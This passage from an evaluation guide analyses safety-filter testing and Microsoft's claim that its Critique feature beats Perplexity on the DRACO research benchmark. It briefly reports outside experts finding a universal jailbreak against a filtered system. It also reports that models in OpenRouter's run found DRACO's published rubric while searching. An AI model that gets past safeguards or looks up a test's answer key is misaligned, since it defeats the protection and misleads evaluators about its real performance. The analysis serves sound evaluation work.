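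The number of attempts also matters less than who makes them. For an earlier version of the system, testers in a paid programme found no single method that got full answers to all the dangerous questions. Experts outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. The rule of three would not have predicted this, because the experts' attempts did not come from the same population as the earlier ones.

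After release, the developer has to keep measuring both errors. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05 percent of traffic, far below the 2 percent in the invented example.

Misses are much harder to count in a live system because nobody reviews most of the outputs that a filter allows. In the two-filter example, fewer than three of the roughly 97,000 allowed outputs are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers will find more by reading outputs that scored just below the threshold, following up users' reports and regularly sending the system requests already labelled harmful.

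Automatic alarms can also warn that requests have changed since the filter was tested. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the best single detector caught 46 of 49 such changes, two detectors together caught 48, and a third added none. The researchers didn't make each detector harder to trigger as they added more, so the extra detections may have come with more false alarms. A second alarm therefore needs to be tested in the same way as a second filter, with the whole system's false-alarm rate held fixed.

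## Examining a product claim: Microsoft's Critique

On 30 March 2026, Microsoft announced Critique, a feature of Researcher. Researcher is the part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that searches for information and writes long reports with citations. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, OpenAI's GPT writes a report, then Anthropic's Claude checks the sources, looks for gaps and writes the improved report itself.

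*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reported that Researcher with Critique beat Perplexity Deep Research, a competing product, by 7.0 points on the DRACO benchmark. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* (2026) described this as "significantly outperforming single-model approaches". That wording credits the lead to the use of two models, which the score alone does not show.

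### What DRACO measures

Staff at the AI search company Perplexity and a Harvard Business School professor created DRACO, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research tasks in ten domains, including finance, law and medicine. The tasks began as requests that had left users of Perplexity's own system dissatisfied. A model then removed personal details and made the requests more specific. One task is to find the size of Saudi Arabia's industrial automation market from 2015 to 2025, the number of robots per 10,000 workers and the projects that Siemens and ABB won.

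Experts wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 39.3 criteria. About 20.5 of these concern factual accuracy, 8.6 breadth and depth, 5.6 presentation and 4.8 citations. A judge model checks whether the report meets each one. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights, and can't fall below zero. Suppose a rubric has three desirable criteria worth 10, 10 and 5 points and one fault worth −10. A report that meets the first and third criteria scores 15/25, or 60 percent. If it also contains the fault, it scores 5/25, or 20 percent.

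The factual score mostly measures whether a report includes the expected facts. Of the 20.5 factual criteria per task, 20.1 describe something the report should state correctly and only 0.4 describe an error. A false statement that the rubric doesn't cover will often not lower the score.

### Seven points and 13.88 percent

Microsoft reported Critique's lead over Perplexity's best version as both 7.0 points and 13.88 percent, which are the same result. Zhong and colleagues had three models judge Perplexity's version, which scored 70.5 percent with Gemini-3-Pro, 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4 with GPT-5.2. Microsoft used GPT-5.2, so Critique must have scored about 57.4, and 7.0 is 13.9 percent of 50.4. The percentage is larger because GPT-5.2 is a stricter judge than the other two. Over a score of 70.5, the same 7 points would be a lead of only 9.9 percent.

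### Perplexity as the alternative

Microsoft took Perplexity's score from the DRACO paper. The two products have different search tools, instructions and underlying models, so we can't tell from the gap between their scores how much Claude's review contributed. Zhong and colleagues' results in that paper show how much the rest of a system matters. With GPT-5.2 as judge, Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search and code tools scored 42.7 percent, while Perplexity's system built on the same model scored 50.4 percent. That 7.7-point difference is larger than Microsoft's lead.

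The way the researchers built the benchmark may have put Perplexity at a disadvantage. The tasks came from dissatisfied Perplexity users, and if Perplexity's system scored above 90 percent on a task, the researchers sent it back to the experts to revise the task or its rubric. They did this for about 45 percent of the tasks, and did not screen tasks by any other system's scores.

Perplexity had also published the tasks and rubrics, so a system with web search could find them. Thomas reports in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* that this happened when OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, ran DRACO in 2026. Its models found the rubric while searching, and OpenRouter had to block the sites that hosted it. Microsoft doesn't mention doing the same. There is no evidence that Researcher found the rubric, but its search logs would show whether it did.

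The result supports the claim that this product scored higher on this benchmark than the best system in the original paper. Microsoft also deserves credit for using another company's benchmark, with criteria written by experts, instead of choosing its own examples.

### The comparison with Microsoft's own system

Microsoft also compared Critique with the single-model version of Researcher, using the same judge. This is much better evidence about the review, because the two versions presumably share most of their tools. Critique gained 3.33 points on breadth and depth, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy. It also improved on citations, though gauravanand gives no figure in the text. All four gains were statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

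The text doesn't define the scale of these gains, so it's unclear how much of the 7-point lead they explain. If each category is scored from 0 to 100, the overall gain was probably about 3 points, because the overall score is roughly a weighted average of the category scores. The single-model Researcher would then have scored about 54 percent, already about 4 points ahead of Perplexity without Claude's review.

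Trade press figures suggest a different scale. *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models* (Smith, 2026) reports improvements of 32 percent in breadth and depth and 46 percent in presentation. For gains of 3.33 and 3.04 points to equal those percentages, the starting scores must have been about 10.4 and 6.6, which would be implausibly low on a scale of 0 to 100. The points may instead be each category's contribution to the overall score, in which case the gains can be added. The total gain would then be at least 8.95 points, and the single-model Researcher would have scored 48.4 percent or less, below Perplexity, so Claude's review would account for the whole lead.

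If the gains add up this way, factual accuracy accounted for at most 29 percent of the improvement, although it makes up more than half of the criteria. Adding a missing fact can raise the factual accuracy score as much as correcting a false one, so the gain is not necessarily a sign that Critique challenges weak claims, as Microsoft takes it to be. Comparing the verdicts on each criterion before and after Claude's review would show how many criteria went from unmet to met and how many went from met to unmet.

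### The missing arm and the missing token counts

Microsoft reports no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft, and no score for Claude working alone. The gain over the single-model version could therefore come from a second pass of any kind, from Claude being better at this work, or from Claude noticing errors that GPT tends to miss. Researcher already has some of what these tests would need, since users can run it with a specific GPT or Claude model.

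A second pass by the same model could plausibly help. According to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), current research agents plan, search and write once, with no built-in step for revising the report after feedback. The study added such a step and tested it on DRACO, but it used oracle feedback, based on which rubric criteria the report had failed. Its results therefore can't show how much an ordinary reviewer's feedback would help.

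Microsoft also published no figures for tokens, time or cost. For comparison, Perplexity's system read an average of 778,711 tokens per task and wrote 8,807. In a system of that size, Claude's review would add roughly 2 percent to the total tokens if Claude only read and rewrote a draft of about 8,807 tokens. It could nearly double the total if Claude opened all the sources again. Microsoft says the citation gains came mainly from better use of existing sources, which suggests that Claude did little new searching, but a buyer would still need the actual numbers.

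### The judge

The judge, GPT-5.2, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the drafts. A preference for its own family's writing could have helped Critique against Perplexity's system, which runs on Claude. It could have hurt Critique against the single-model Researcher, because Claude had rewritten GPT's text in Critique. That assumes the single-model version used GPT, which Microsoft doesn't specify.

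The DRACO paper gives little sign that GPT-5.2 favours OpenAI's systems. Gemini-3-Pro scored OpenAI's o3 research agent 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 scored them almost equal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Opus 9.3 points above the o3 agent. These results also contradict Zhong and colleagues' statement that the order of the systems was stable across judges, although the top two places never changed.

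The size of a lead also depends on the judge. Perplexity's lead over Opus 4.6 with ordinary tools was 10.7 points with Gemini-3-Pro, 7.7 with GPT-5.2 and 5.4 with Sonnet 4.5. Critique's 7-point lead might have been a few points larger or smaller with another judge. Microsoft points out that GPT-5.2 is the strictest of the three, but a strict judge may not be accurate. Zhong and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Pro as their main judge after comparing models with human graders, and it is the only one of the three from outside the GPT and Claude families. Scores from all three judges would have strengthened Microsoft's case.

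### The repeated runs

Microsoft evaluated each question in five independent runs and says it followed the paper's procedure. In the paper, the judge graded the same report five times. The grades were consistent, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.6 points across overall scores and pass rates, but regrading a report doesn't measure how much the score would change if the system wrote a new one. Microsoft's description doesn't make clear whether it also regraded the same report or generated five reports per question, which would make its evidence stronger than the paper's.

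It isn't clear whether the reported standard error of 1.90 refers to Critique's lead over Perplexity or only to Critique's own score. If it refers to the lead, the 95 percent interval for the lead is 3.3 to 10.7 points. If it refers to Critique's score and Perplexity's score is equally uncertain, the standard error of the lead is about 2.7 and the interval is 1.7 to 12.3 points. The lead is statistically significant in both cases, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of tasks.

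The tests within domains are harder to assess because Microsoft doesn't explain how it combined the five runs of each task. It found significant gains over its single-model system in eight of the ten domains, which contain ten tasks each on average. With ten paired scores, the average gain has to be at least about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the gains to be significant. If the analysis counted the five runs as separate observations, 0.28 times would be enough, and some of the eight results might not be significant if each task were counted once.

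### OpenRouter's test of a similar idea

No independent test of Critique on DRACO seems to have been published. Steel.dev's *DRACO*, a leaderboard last updated on 23 June 2026, doesn't list it. Scores from other tests can't replace an independent test, because they vary too much with the judge and set-up. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent in Anthropic's test and 58.8 percent in OpenRouter's. The product may also have changed since March. In August, Microsoft's *RM558538* (2026), an entry in its product roadmap, still listed Critique as a preview, with general release planned for December.

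OpenRouter's test includes the kind of comparison that Microsoft left out, though for a different product. Its Fusion system has several models research a question separately, then merges their reports. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not from the same family as any model in this table.

| System | DRACO score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| Two Opus 4.8 reports, merged by Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
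| One Opus 4.8 and one GPT-5.5 report, merged by Opus 4.8 | 67.6% |

The mixed system beat Opus alone by 8.8 points, but merging two Opus reports gained 6.7. Replacing one of them with a GPT-5.5 report added only 2.1 points, and part of that may be because GPT-5.5 was slightly better alone. Thomas gives no margin of error and did not test merging two GPT-5.5 reports. OpenRouter sells the system it tested, so it had reason to promote mixing models, yet it found that most of the gain over Opus didn't require a second model. The same could be true of Critique's gain, though reviewing a report is a different task from merging two.

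### An experiment that would settle the question

The smallest useful experiment needs two new arms. GPT writes one draft per task, then GPT reviews one copy in a fresh session and Claude reviews another. Both reviewers get the same instructions, access to sources and token budget, and the testers record how many tokens each one uses. The difference between the two final scores is the effect of having Claude do the review instead of GPT. Scoring the original drafts as well would show how much each review helps.

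The earlier sample-size formula works here if σ², the variance of the score differences between the arms, replaces d, giving n = 7.85σ²/g². Nobody has published σ for this comparison. Microsoft's standard error of 1.90 over 100 tasks would correspond to a standard deviation of 19 points. Starting both arms from the same drafts should make σ smaller.

| Standard deviation of the differences | Tasks needed to detect 3 points | Tasks needed to detect 1.5 points |
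|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 350 |
| 15 points | 200 | 790 |
| 19 points | 310 | 1,260 |

If Critique's total gain over the single-model system is about 3 points, 310 tasks would be a cautious choice for testing whether Claude accounts for all of it. DRACO has 100, so the testers would have to write about 210 more, and an expert needs 45 to 60 minutes just to draft each rubric. A small pilot could show that fewer tasks are enough. If the gain is closer to 9 points, the existing 100 would be plenty.

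The judge should be a Gemini model, with experts checking a sample of its verdicts. The testers should also block websites that contain the rubrics. A clear win for Claude's reviews would show that the choice of second model matters, but the reason might be that Claude is the better reviewer. To rule that out, the testers would need the factorial design described earlier, in which both models also review drafts written by Claude.
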